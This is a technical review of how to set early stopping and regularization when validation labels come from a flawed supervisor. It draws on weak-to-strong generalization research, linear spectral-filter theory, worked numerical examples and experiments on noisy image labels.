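# Setting early stopping and regularization when the only validation labels are flawed

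## What has to be chosen, and what is wrong with the labels used to choose it?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on labelled examples of a particular task. The labels often come from a source that makes mistakes. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) divides such imperfect supervision into incomplete, inexact and inaccurate labels. Inaccurate labels are wrong for some inputs, and a model that trains on them for long enough, and with enough freedom, can learn the mistakes along with the task. Someone therefore has to decide how long to train and how tightly to restrain the model, usually with the help of more labels from the same flawed source.

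### The pipeline

The supervisor is the source of the labels, and the student is the model that learns from them. Supervisors can be models of different sizes, hand-written rules, language models acting as judges, or human experts (Li and Cai, 2026, *Accuracy Is Not Value*). Weak labels are the labels a supervisor gives, some of which are wrong. Clean labels are labels that experimenters treat as correct and use to measure the student's actual performance.

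In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI set up the experiment that much later work follows. They were concerned that people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used a small language model in place of the fallible human. They split the dataset for each of 22 text-classification tasks in half, trained the small model on the clean labels of one half, and used its predicted class probabilities on the other half as weak labels. They then fine-tuned a larger model on the weak labels for at most two epochs, or passes through the training data. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on clean labels and called the resulting performance the ceiling.

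The students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. But when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on clean labels often rose and then fell well before the end of the first epoch, so stopping at the peak would have produced a better student.

### Stopping early and penalizing the fit

Each training step adjusts the student's weights (its internal numbers) so that its predictions fit the labels a little better. The stopping time is the step or epoch at which the experimenter stops training the student. The standard way to choose it uses a validation set, a group of labelled examples that the student never trains on. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* gives the textbook method, in which the experimenter sets aside a third of the data, trains on the rest, and measures the error on the set-aside part every few epochs. The experimenter stops as soon as that error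 is higher than at the previous check, and keeps the weights from the previous check.

Real validation curves are too jagged for this. In one of Prechelt's examples, the validation error passed through 16 local minima, the lowest at epoch 205, before severe overfitting set in at about epoch 400 (error on new examples grew while the fit to the training labels still improved). The usual remedy is a patience parameter, the number of checks without improvement allowed before training stops. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, stop after ten epochs without improvement and return to the best saved model.

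Suppose validation accuracy over seven epochs is 70, 74, 73, 75, 74, 73 and 72%. The textbook recipe stops at the third epoch and keeps the model from the second. With a patience of three, training continues to the seventh epoch and the experimenter keeps the model from the fourth, at 75%. Prechelt found that, across 1,296 training runs, slower stopping criteria improved performance on new examples by about 4% on average but made training take about four times as long.

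Explicit regularization leaves the length of training alone and changes the quantity that training minimizes. McGill University's *Regularization*, a chapter of course notes, gives the most common form, which adds a penalty on the size of the weights:

penalized loss = loss on the labels + λ‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ is the regularization strength. The penalty goes by several names, among them L2 regularization, Tikhonov regularization and weight decay. With a linear model and a squared-error loss the method is ridge regression, and a single weight is enough to show its effect. For inputs x and labels y, the ridge solution is

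w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

When λ is zero, this is the ordinary least-squares fit. If Σx² is 10, a λ of 10 halves the least-squares weight and a λ of 90 cuts it to a tenth. A heavily penalized student fits its labels loosely, which protects it from the wrong labels but may also make it miss part of the task.

How much a penalty helps in practice is less certain. Burns and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and stronger weight decay, and found no significant improvement from either. They did not tune these methods carefully, and they point out that their students were rather bad at copying the supervisor anyway, so there was less copying for a penalty to prevent.

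The length of training and the strength of a regularizer also affect each other. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a pilot study of Mixup, a regularizer that trains the model on blends of two images and their labels. The study used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a label noise rate of 25%. Mixup's advantage over plain training was 1.8 percentage points after 60 epochs, 5.9 after 120 and 7.2 after 180. When the length of each run was chosen using validation data, the advantage was 1.9 points. Most of the larger advantage in the longer runs arose because the plain model had trained past its best point, so a comparison of regularization strengths at one fixed length may mostly measure the effect of a badly chosen stopping time.

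The best stopping time and penalty strength λ are not known in advance, and training error can't be used to choose them. Training error generally falls as training continues and never rises as λ shrinks, so minimizing it would lead to the longest possible training with no penalty. Notes from McGill University therefore advise choosing λ on a validation set, and the same reasoning applies to the stopping time. But according to Prechelt, validation error is an unbiased estimate of real performance if the data are representative. A validation set with wrong labels may fail that condition even when its inputs are representative.

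### Three kinds of label error

How badly it fails depends on what makes a label go wrong. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes three cases.

Under uniform random flips, every example is equally likely to be mislabelled, regardless of its content. A labeller who sometimes hits a random wrong key makes this kind of error. With three classes and an error rate of η, the label stays correct with probability 1 − η and changes to each of the other two classes with probability η/2.

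Under class-dependent flips, the chance that a label is wrong depends only on the true class. Toner and Storkey give the example of animal pictures in which some wolves are labelled "dog". Every wolf picture has the same chance of this error, whether it is sharp or blurred, and a goldfish picture may have none.

Input-dependent errors vary from example to example within a class. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical image diagnosis as the standard example, since an image's quality or difficulty affects whether its label is right. A doctor who overlooks faint tumours in one batch of scans will overlook them in the next. An error is systematic if it depends on the input in this way and would recur when the supervisor labelled similar inputs again.

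Burns and colleagues classify the errors of their small models as input-dependent and consider them much harder to deal with than uniform noise. To test how much the pattern of errors matters when their number is fixed, they flipped as many clean labels as a given weak model gets wrong. In one version they chose the examples at random, and the student often kept improving throughout training. In another they chose the longest prompts, and the student picked up the errors much faster than it did those of a real weak model.

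Li and Cai derive a related result mathematically for students whose predictions are a linear function of the labels. In their two-dimensional example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both of two scenarios, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference between the scenarios is whether the supervisors' large errors lie in a direction the student can represent.

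### Why a held-out part of the weak labels repeats systematic errors

A weak validation set consists of held-out examples labelled by the same supervisor as the training data. The obvious way to get one is to set aside some of the weakly labelled examples before training. This keeps the student from training on those examples, but it doesn't correct their labels.

Suppose a supervisor labels 10,000 yes-or-no questions, getting the 1,000 longest wrong and the rest right. If the experimenter holds out 2,000 questions at random, about 200 of them will have wrong labels. A student that has mastered the task will agree with about 90% of the held-out labels, while a student that has learned to answer the longest questions incorrectly, as the supervisor does, will agree with all of them. Validation therefore selects the second student, although its true accuracy is 90% and the first student's is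 100%. A larger validation set would make both scores more precise but would not change their order.

Random flips do not have this effect. They fall independently in the training and held-out examples, so a student that memorizes the flipped training labels gains nothing from them on the held-out examples. When the errors are systematic, the student can learn a pattern from the training half that also holds in the validation half. Toner and Storkey give the example of a labeller who adds a small positive amount to every numerical target. The model learns to predict too high, and early stopping is unlikely to correct the shift because the validation targets are also too high.

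Experimenters who study label noise often corrupt the validation labels on purpose. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026), for instance, adds the same type and rate of noise to the training and validation labels and leaves only the test labels clean. Methods for choosing settings with such labels have had less attention. In the neighbouring field of partial-label learning, each example comes with several candidate labels, one of which is right. Wang and colleagues complain that this field lacks principled model selection, even though the choice of model substantially affects performance.

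### Measuring what a choice costs

Plain accuracy is awkward for comparing experiments, because supervisors and students differ so much between them. Burns and colleagues therefore introduced the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

All three terms are accuracies on clean labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

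PGR measures the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that a student recovers, so a higher PGR does not always mean a better student. In an image-recognition test by the same researchers, a supervisor with 56.6% accuracy labelled pictures for two students. One reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.58. The other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of only 0.42. A point of accuracy also changes PGR more when the gap is smaller. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) pairs a small and a large Qwen model, and on one task the supervisor scores 83.8% and the ceiling is 93.4%, so one point of accuracy changes PGR by about 0.1. When the supervisor is within two points of the ceiling, one point changes PGR by at least 0.5, and ordinary measurement noise can make the comparison unreliable.

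The oracle choice is the stopping time or regularization strength that gives the best student according to clean labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, define the oracle stopping time as the moment of lowest error on new examples. They call it an "oracle quantity" because finding it in practice would take validation data. That moment can be the end of training. In their experiments, a fifth of the training images had random labels, yet the larger and deeper networks did best after fitting all of those labels. This finding may not carry over to systematic errors, but a good selection rule should allow for training to the end.

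Nobody can use the oracle choice outside an experiment, because it requires clean labels for a task that has only weak ones, and someone with plenty of clean labels would do better to train on them. Burns and colleagues therefore describe their own use of it as cheating, but they report it because it separates the loss from picking the wrong step from the loss that no choice of step could avoid. Suppose, with the supervisor at 60% and the ceiling at 80% as before, that the student peaks at 70% and the validation set picks a later step at which it scores 68%. The PGR is 0.4, and the oracle choice would have given 0.5. Poor selection accounts for the missing 0.1. No stopping rule could recover the other 0.5, since no step of that training run produced a better student. On Burns and colleagues' language tasks, stopping by weak labels lost about 10 percentage points of PGR compared with the oracle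 choice. Such figures may be slightly too high, since the best of many noisy test scores tends to overstate how good the model is.

This leaves two questions. When do weak validation labels lead to a choice close to the oracle's? When they do not, what other information can we use to set the stopping time and regularization strength?

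## Why can a student do best partway through training on flawed labels?

A student fits some parts of its labels much faster than others. If the task lies mostly in the parts it fits quickly, and the supervisor's mistakes lie mostly in the parts it fits slowly, then partway through training the student has learned most of the task and few of the mistakes. A short formula describes this exactly for linear models with squared-error loss.

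### Stopping times and penalties as filters

Consider a student whose prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features and whose weights all start at zero. The features divide the labels into separate patterns (mathematically, the eigenvectors of the features' covariance). Each pattern has an eigenvalue ψ, which measures how strongly the features express it. Under gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the gap between predictions and labels shrinks in each pattern at the rate ψ. After time t the student has therefore fitted this share of the pattern:

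share fitted by time t = 1 − exp(−ψt)

A function of this kind is a spectral filter. It gives how much of each pattern the student has fitted by a given stopping time. The student takes a time of about 0.69/ψ to fit half of a pattern with eigenvalue ψ, so a pattern with a hundredth of the eigenvalue takes a hundred times as long.

A student with two inputs shows where such differences come from. One input is +1 or −1, and the other, independently, is +0.1 or −0.1. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its input, and the resulting change in the prediction is proportional to that size again. The small input's contribution therefore grows at 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times the speed, and the two eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01. These speeds don't depend on whether the labels are right, so the student fits a mistake as fast as it would fit the truth in the same pattern.

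Ridge regression has a filter too. If the loss is an average over the examples, a penalty of strength λ gives

share fitted under penalty λ = ψ / (ψ + λ)

Both filters pass nearly all of a pattern with a large eigenvalue and almost nothing of one with a tiny eigenvalue. Setting λ = 1/t approximately matches them, so a longer run corresponds to a weaker penalty. A pattern whose eigenvalue equals λ is then 50% fitted under ridge and 63% fitted under early stopping. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) point out in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that no choice of λ makes the two filters identical for every eigenvalue. But they prove that, with λ = 1/t, the early-stopped model's error is at most 1.69 times the ridge model's for any inputs.

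The factor of 1.69 comes from comparing the filters one pattern at a time. Early stopping never leaves more of a pattern unfitted than the matching ridge penalty does, and it never fits more than about 1.3 times as much. Because the error is squared, 1.3 becomes 1.69. The guarantee doesn't hold in reverse, since ridge can be worse than early stopping by a much larger factor.

### A worked example with two patterns

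Let e1 and e2 be two patterns of unit size that don't overlap, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, as for the two inputs above. The truth is e1, but the supervisor labels every input with e1 + 0.5 e2. This systematic error has a squared size of 0.5² = 0.25.

At time t the student predicts (1 − exp(−t)) e1 + 0.5(1 − exp(−0.01t)) e2. It still lacks a share exp(−t) of e1, and everything it has fitted of e2 is wrong. Because the patterns don't overlap, the squares of these two faults simply add up:

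true error = exp(−2t) + 0.25(1 − exp(−0.01t))²

| Time t | Share of e1 fitted | Share of e2 fitted | True error | True error under ridge, λ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.135 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 86% | 2% | 0.018 | 0.111 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 4.5% | 0.0006 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 100% | 18% | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.100 | 0.063 |
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 0.247 | 0.174 |
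| no limit | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The untrained student predicts zero everywhere and has an error of 1. Its error falls below the supervisor's error of 0.25 at about t = 0.7 and reaches its minimum, about 0.0006, near t = 4.6. It then rises back towards 0.25 as the student slowly learns e2.

The true error stays below 0.01 from about t = 2.3 to t = 22, so a selection rule could stop at half the best time, or even four times it, and still find an excellent student. Getting that close is difficult without clean labels. The misfit to the supervisor's labels falls throughout training, so selecting on a weak validation set would favour the last step, whereas the discrepancy principle, given the correct noise level of 0.25, would stop near t = 2.25.

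Ridge does worse here than early stopping. Its best error is about 0.008, at a λ of about 0.067, which is some 13 times the best error from early stopping. At t = 4.6, early stopping leaves 1% of e1 unfitted, while the matching ridge penalty, λ = 1/t, leaves 18%. Ali and colleagues find that early stopping has between 1 and 1.22 times the error of ridge when both use their best settings, but they average over truths that favour no direction. In this example the truth lies entirely in the fast pattern, so a sharper filter gives a lower error. Setting λ = 1/t is therefore a reasonable way to convert between a stopping time and a ridge penalty, though the two methods may differ a good deal in error.

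In this example, the benefit of stopping early depends on where the mistakes lie. If e1 and e2 both had an eigenvalue of 1, the student would fit the same share f of both, and its error would be (1 − f)² + 0.25f². Its lowest error would be 0.2, at f = 0.8, a small improvement on the supervisor's 0.25 that comes purely from shrinking the predictions. If the original eigenvalues were swapped instead, the student would fit the mistake a hundred times faster than the truth. Its error would rise to about 1.17 near t = 3 and then fall towards 0.25 without going below it, so the student should train to the end.

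If a language model's features strongly represent prompt length, a student can quickly learn label errors that depend on length, and early stopping gives little protection against them. This may be why Burns and colleagues saw students pick up errors on the longest prompts so quickly.

### Why a small supervisor's mistakes come late

The two-pattern example assumes that the supervisor's mistakes lie in a slow pattern. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, study a setting where this arises without being assumed. Their supervisor and student are both random-feature networks, which have a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer, but the student has many neurons and the supervisor only a few. The supervisor learns the true function as well as its size allows, so its errors come only from being small. The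 student starts from zero and trains on the supervisor's outputs.

Stopping is essential in this setting because a student that trains forever ends up as a copy of its supervisor. It trains on the supervisor's whole output, with no limit on the number of examples, and is large enough to reproduce that output. Medvedev and colleagues also prove a limit on how much stopping can achieve. For a true function of unit size, the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the supervisor's error. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's error can't fall below 0.0075, no matter when training stops.

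In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (October 2026), Oliveira and Paquette derived the error of an infinitely wide student at every stopping time. They split the error into bias and variance by imagining many supervisors of the same size, each with its own random first layer. The bias is the squared error of the average of these supervisors' students. The variance measures how far one supervisor's student strays from that average. Bias falls during training while variance rises, and the student does best when their sum is smallest.

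"Variance" here refers to differences between supervisors. A real student has only one supervisor, whose mistakes are systematic, so the result applies to systematic errors more directly than theories that assume independent noise in each label do.

A supervisor's limited size acts, on average, like a ridge penalty. It passes on a share ψ/(ψ + ν) of each pattern in the truth, where ν is roughly the smallest eigenvalue that the supervisor has enough neurons to handle. The student then fits a share 1 − exp(−ψt) of what it receives. Multiplying the two shares and subtracting the result from 1 gives what the average student still lacks:

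average shortfall at time t = (ν + ψ exp(−ψt)) / (ψ + ν)

If the truth is a single pattern with ψ = 9ν, long training reduces the shortfall to 0.1 and the bias, which is its square, to 0.01. The supervisor's error is 0.1, the sum of the same 0.01 bias and a variance of 0.09. Early stopping can reduce the variance but cannot bring the bias below 0.01, because the supervisor's labels never contained that part of the truth. Oliveira and Paquette prove more generally that, for any truth of unit size, the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's.

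The two-pattern example falls far below this bound (0.0006 versus 0.25² = 0.0625) because its supervisor was not trained as well as it could have been. Multiplying all the supervisor's outputs by 0.8 would have cut its error from 0.25 to 0.2. The bounds also assume that the student starts from zero, so they do not limit a pre-trained model that can already do much of the task.

How close a student comes to the bound depends on when it stops training. Oliveira and Paquette use inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and truths built from spherical harmonics, which are like waves of different frequencies on a sphere. Harmonics of higher degree vary more finely, and each additional degree takes the student roughly d times as long to learn. For a truth of degree two and a supervisor with d³ neurons, the supervisor's error shrinks in proportion to 1/d and the best student's in proportion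 to 1/d². A student that stops before it has learned degree two has a large error even if its supervisor is nearly perfect. If it trains until it reaches the degrees at the edge of the supervisor's capacity, where most of the supervisor's mistakes lie, its error returns to the same order as the supervisor's.

Different truths therefore need different stopping times, and different parts of a single truth can also need different ones. One of the paper's examples combines a large component of degree two with a tiny component of degree four, and the supervisor, with d⁵ neurons, can learn both. If the truth had only one of these components, the student could reach the square of the supervisor's error. With both, it can't, because by the time it has learned the degree-four component, it has also copied the supervisor's degree-four mistakes. The supervisor's error is of order 1/d³, and the best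 student's is of order 1/d⁵ rather than the squared error of 1/d⁶.

In another example, the supervisor has only d³ neurons and cannot represent the degree-four component. In that case, no stopping time improves on the supervisor by more than a constant factor, because the student can filter out mistakes but cannot recover what the labels leave out. Someone who finds a good stopping time on one task should therefore be careful about reusing it on another, even with the same student and supervisor.

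These theorems are about formulas for the errors, and applying the formulas to actual networks requires assuming that the random features behave like Gaussian ones. The formulas closely match simulations in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions. It is less certain that the results apply to language models, because they change their features, while random-feature networks only learn how to weight them.

### What a better penalty can add

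In these results the supervisor was trained as well as possible. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) study a supervisor that was not. Their supervisor and student are both ridge regressions on the same kind of input, which varies equally in every direction, and the numbers of input features and examples are both large. The supervisor trains on noisy true labels with its own penalty, and the student trains on the supervisor's predictions.

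The supervisor's best ridge penalty is the noise variance times the ratio of inputs to training examples. With a noise variance of 1, 200 inputs and 400 examples, that is 0.5. If the supervisor used a penalty of 0.5 or more, no ridge student can beat it. If it used less, say 0.1, its predictions contain too much noise, and a student can correct for this with its own penalty. When the student has more examples than inputs, any positive penalty below some threshold lets it beat the supervisor. When it has fewer, the penalty also has to exceed a minimum, and in some settings no penalty works.

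This is the equal-eigenvalue case from above on a larger scale. When all directions have the same strength, a ridge penalty shrinks truth and mistakes alike, which helps only if the supervisor shrank too little. The right penalty for the student therefore depends on how the supervisor was trained, which someone with only the labels may not know.

Moniri and Hassani then let the student use a weighted penalty, which restrains some directions more than others. If the penalty is light on the directions that matter for the task, the student can outperform even a supervisor with the best possible ridge penalty. They suggest that pre-training, or an architecture better suited to the task, may give a real student this advantage.

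*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* studies random-feature models, where the eigenvalues are again unequal. It shows that a ridge student's advantage can exceed a constant factor and change the rate at which error falls as the models and datasets grow.

A student can outperform its supervisor without a penalty or early stopping. In one setting of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), supervisor and student are the same linear model with the same features, and both train to convergence without a penalty. Whether the student does better depends entirely on how many weakly labelled examples it gets, so the size of the dataset acts as a form of regularization.

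### Students that learn their own features

The filter formula is exact only while the features stay fixed. Fine-tuning changes them, and Burns and colleagues got better students by fine-tuning than by training only a final linear layer. Two theoretical studies of small convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, suggest that the order of events is often similar.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) studies labels flipped at random. Each input contains a signal, which depends on the true class, and noise unique to that input. At the end of an early stage, the network assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. Later it fits some of the wrong labels by memorizing the noise in those inputs. The signal is the fast pattern here because, unlike the noise, it recurs in every example.

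*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a supervisor whose errors depend on the input. The data contain easy signals, which the supervisor can learn, and hard signals, which it cannot. Some inputs have only an easy signal, some only a hard one, and some both. The supervisor labels inputs with an easy signal almost perfectly and guesses on the rest. Inputs with both signals are therefore almost always labeled correctly, and the student learns the hard signal from them too.

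In their simulation, 30% of the inputs carried only a hard signal, and the supervisor's accuracy was 85.1%, about what guessing on that 30% would give. They trained students on three amounts of weakly labelled data:

- With 75 examples, the student fitted all its labels, mistakes included, and ended up about as accurate as the supervisor.
- With 2,000 examples, it again fitted all its labels, yet it finished clearly ahead of the supervisor.
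- With 20,000 examples, it came close to perfect accuracy early on and then lost the gain as training continued.

With few examples, the student can fit a wrong label by memorizing the noise in that one input, which leaves what it has learned about the signals largely intact. Oh and colleagues prove that this can produce an excellent student, provided there are not too few examples, so early stopping is not strictly required in their finite-sample setting. With abundant data, the student learns the signals faster than it memorizes, and it soon gets nearly everything right.

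In the paper's experiments, the student then begins to unlearn the hard signal. The paper's explanation, which it doesn't prove, is that the student already agrees with the correct labels, so those examples hardly affect its weights any more and the wrong labels dominate the updates. So in this simulation, having more weak labels made the choice of stopping time matter more.

Their test on altered images of handwritten digits fits this account only loosely. After 300 epochs, the student was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 examples, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. But each size had only five runs, and the standard deviation of the student's accuracy across runs was 1.2 to 4 points.

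Stopping early may also help a pre-trained student keep the features it uses for other tasks. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, model a student that already has groups of neurons for several tasks and learns one of these tasks from a supervisor. They prove that after a certain number of steps the student has learned the task and largely kept the features it uses for the others, provided the other tasks have many more neurons. The proof covers training only up to that point, so it does not show how fast the other features would deteriorate afterwards. A validation set for the new task alone would not detect that deterioration.

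### When the error falls twice

So far the true error has had a single low point, but it can also fall, rise and fall again, which researchers call epoch-wise double descent. Adding one pattern to the worked example produces this. The truth is now e1 + 0.8 e3, where e3 has an eigenvalue of 0.0001, and the supervisor gives e1 + 0.5 e2 + 0.8 e3. The student learns e1 first, then the mistake e2, and finally e3, the rest of the truth. Its true error falls from 1.64 to 0.64 at about t = 5, rises to 0.83 near t = 370, and then falls towards 0.25.

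Stopping at the first minimum would keep a student with an error of 0.64, while training to the end would give 0.25. Adding patience hardly helps, because the error does not drop below 0.64 again until about t = 2,500. A rule that waits that long would waste much of the training on tasks with only one minimum.

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, similarly explain double descent for random noise. Each pattern contributes a U-shaped curve to the total error. The curve falls while the student learns the truth in that pattern and rises as the student fits the noise there. Curves for patterns with different eigenvalues reach their minimums at different times, so the total error can have two low points. In their two-feature example, both features matter equally, but one has an eigenvalue of 1 and the other 0.0225, so the student learns the second about 44 times more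 slowly.

Which low point is better seems to depend on the amount of noise. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021), the error of networks trained on clean labels kept falling. In the wider networks, with about 2.5 to 5% of the labels wrong, double descent appeared and the lowest error came at the end of training. With 10% wrong, the first low point was lower, so early stopping was better. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also found no double descent without label noise. It attributes double descent to changes in the features, which deteriorate while the error rises, and reports that the wrong labels later dominate the updates to the final layer. These experiments all used random label noise. A supervisor's systematic errors can have the same effect, as the three-pattern example shows, but it is less clear how often they would.

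Heckel and Yilmaz also found a partial remedy. They trained two image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomly wrong, and in both, test error fell, rose, and fell again. When they slowed the fastest-learning layers so that all layers learned at a similar pace, the second fall disappeared and the best early-stopped model improved. But someone then has to choose each layer's learning speed, usually with the same validation labels.

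## When does a validation set with wrong labels still pick the right model?

A validation set can give the wrong error for every student and still be useful, because choosing a stopping time or a penalty only requires ranking the students correctly. A student's clean error is its error against correct labels, and its noisy error is its error against the flawed ones. A weak validation set measures only the noisy error, but the choice is still right if the student with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest clean error.

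### Uniform random flips

The order is safest under uniform random flips. There are c classes, each label is wrong with probability η, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other c − 1 classes. Consider a student whose clean error is R:

- On the inputs it gets right, it disagrees with the label only when the label is wrong, which has probability η.
- On the inputs it gets wrong, it disagrees with the label unless the label has flipped to the student's own wrong answer, which has probability η/(c − 1).

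Weighting each probability by how often it applies gives

noisy error = (1 − R) × η + R × (1 − η/(c − 1))

and collecting the terms in R gives a straight line:

noisy error = clean error × (1 − cη/(c − 1)) + η

As long as the bracket is positive, a student with lower clean error also has lower noisy error. This requires the label flips to be independent of the student's mistakes, as they are when the flips are random and the student never trained on the validation examples.

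With two classes and 20% of labels flipped, the bracketed factor is 0.6. Clean errors of 10% and 15% become noisy errors of 26% and 29%. The better student still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 5 points to 3.

Detecting the smaller lead takes more data. Suppose the two students are scored on the same validation set and give different answers on 15% of the inputs. Only those inputs affect the difference between their scores. With correct labels, about 240 validation examples make the lead twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). With 20% of the labels flipped, it takes about 660, or 2.8 times as many. For two classes and a flip rate of η, the general multiplier is about 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 1.6 at 10% flips, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. At 50% the labels contain no information about the task, and above 50% the worse student tends to score higher.

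In practice, one usually chooses among dozens of epochs, which makes it more likely that a mediocre one scores well by chance. The validation examples also have to come out of the training data, which Toner and Storkey warn may be impractical when labels are scarce. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025), which proposes a rule that needs no validation set, also found that larger held-out sets select models more precisely.

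More classes make the ranking more robust because the wrong labels are spread more thinly. With ten classes, flipping 36% of the labels shrinks every accuracy gap between models to 0.6 of its size, and the ranking holds up to 90%. Toner and Storkey trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 36% of the labels flipped. The noisy and clean accuracies after each epoch fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

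*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) had already argued that a small noisy validation set is reliable enough for model selection. It pointed out that many label-noise experiments on CIFAR-10 tuned their settings on 10,000 clean examples, which someone with only noisy labels would not have.

### Class-preserving noise

Real label errors are rarely uniform. A weaker condition than uniformity is that the noise is class-preserving, meaning that it doesn't change the most probable label for any input. Whether noise meets this condition depends on how the errors are distributed. With ten classes and uniform flips, 80% of the labels can be wrong and the noise is still class-preserving, since the true class keeps 20% of the labels and each other class gets about 9%. But if a supervisor always mislabels the longest tenth of the questions, the noise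 is not class-preserving, even though only 10% of the labels are wrong.

Toner and Storkey prove that class-preserving noise is harmless if one of the candidates is the best possible classifier, which predicts the most probable class for every input, because no other candidate can then have a lower noisy error. Training seldom produces such a classifier. They also prove that, without one, only uniform random flips that are class-preserving guarantee the right choice for every set of candidates and all data.

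The proof begins with a single input. Every pair of students is ranked correctly only if the noise preserves the order of the classes by probability, including ties. If the input certainly belongs to one class, the other classes are tied at zero and must stay tied, so the noise must spread wrong labels evenly over them. If all classes are equally likely, they must stay tied too, so the flip rate must be the same for every class. The last step shows that the flip rate can't vary between inputs either.

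To see what goes wrong if it does, suppose half the images are sharp and always labeled correctly, while the other half are blurred and 40% of their labels are flipped. There are two classes, so the noise is class-preserving.

| | Clean error on sharp images | Clean error on blurred images | Clean error overall | Noisy error overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 20% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Student B | 0% | 24% | 12% | 22.4% |

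Student A is more accurate, but selecting on noisy error would pick student B by a wide margin. A mistake on a sharp image adds a full error to the noisy score, while one on a blurred image adds only 0.2 on average, because the wrong answer often matches a wrong label. A noisy validation set therefore gives too little weight to mistakes on inputs with unreliable labels.

This adds a term to the formula, equal to c/(c − 1) times the covariance between an input's flip rate and the student's chance of getting that input right. If the two are uncorrelated for every candidate, the ranking is correct. Toner and Storkey doubt that we can assume this, because the students have trained on labels with the same noise.

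When label flips depend only on the true class, they derive a limit on how much accuracy can be lost by choosing a student on noisy accuracy, but the limit is loose. Under pairwise noise, all mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label, such as "dog" for wolves. If the flip rate is 40% and the best noisy accuracy during training is 50%, the chosen student could be as much as 33 points less accurate than the best one. From the theory alone, they expected stopping on noisy accuracy to do much worse than stopping on clean accuracy under most kinds of noise.

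### Image experiments with artificial noise

Toner and Storkey's experiments turned out much better than that. They made ten noisy datasets by corrupting the labels of standard image collections. Four had uniform label flips and four had class-dependent ones. In the class-dependent version of CIFAR-10, for example, they relabeled 40% of trucks as automobiles, 40% of cats as dogs, and 40% of dogs as cats.

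In the other two datasets, the noise depended on the image. For one of them, the researchers replaced a random share of the labels with the predictions of a linear classifier that was right only 28% of the time. These labels resemble a weak supervisor's, except that a real weak supervisor would repeat its mistake on every similar input.

They trained networks for 100 to 150 epochs with each of six loss functions, and repeated every setting three times. They stopped on noisy validation accuracy, with a patience of ten epochs. In 93% of the settings, the result was at least as good as stopping on clean accuracy, or the two error ranges overlapped. Stopping on noisy accuracy also beat training to the end in 75% of the settings. The gap was large on MNIST with 80% of the labels replaced at random and the usual cross-entropy loss, where accuracy was 88.4% with noisy stopping, 88.3% with clean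 stopping, and 34.2% when training ran to the end.

The 93% figure somewhat overstates how often noisy stopping matches clean stopping, because error ranges from three runs can be wide. In one setting with image-dependent noise, noisy stopping averaged 53.9% and clean stopping 75.1%, but this counts as a match because the noisy result had a standard deviation of 27.9 points. Most of the other differences were small, and the researchers report that the chosen model was generally within one percentage point of the best.

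In some settings, early stopping lost to full training for reasons other than noisy labels. On CIFAR-10 with class-dependent noise, training to the end beat stopping on noisy validation accuracy with all six loss functions, but it also beat stopping on clean validation accuracy every time. The runs stopped after ten epochs without improvement, which was probably before the best model appeared.

Noisy validation labels were much less reliable for choosing the depth of a decision tree. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and its maximum depth limits how closely it can fit the labels. Toner and Storkey generated a dataset of 2,000 examples in three classes, with 42% pairwise noise, and trained trees of increasing depth. The depth with the highest noisy validation accuracy gave a clean accuracy 18% below the best. When they trained a small neural network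 on the same data, its noisy and clean accuracies peaked almost together.

Both cases had the same class-preserving noise, so the kind of candidates being compared must matter too. Choosing a tree's depth is more like choosing a regularization strength than a stopping time. All the good results above come from comparing epochs of a single run, so they are weaker evidence that noisy validation accuracy works for choosing a regularization strength.

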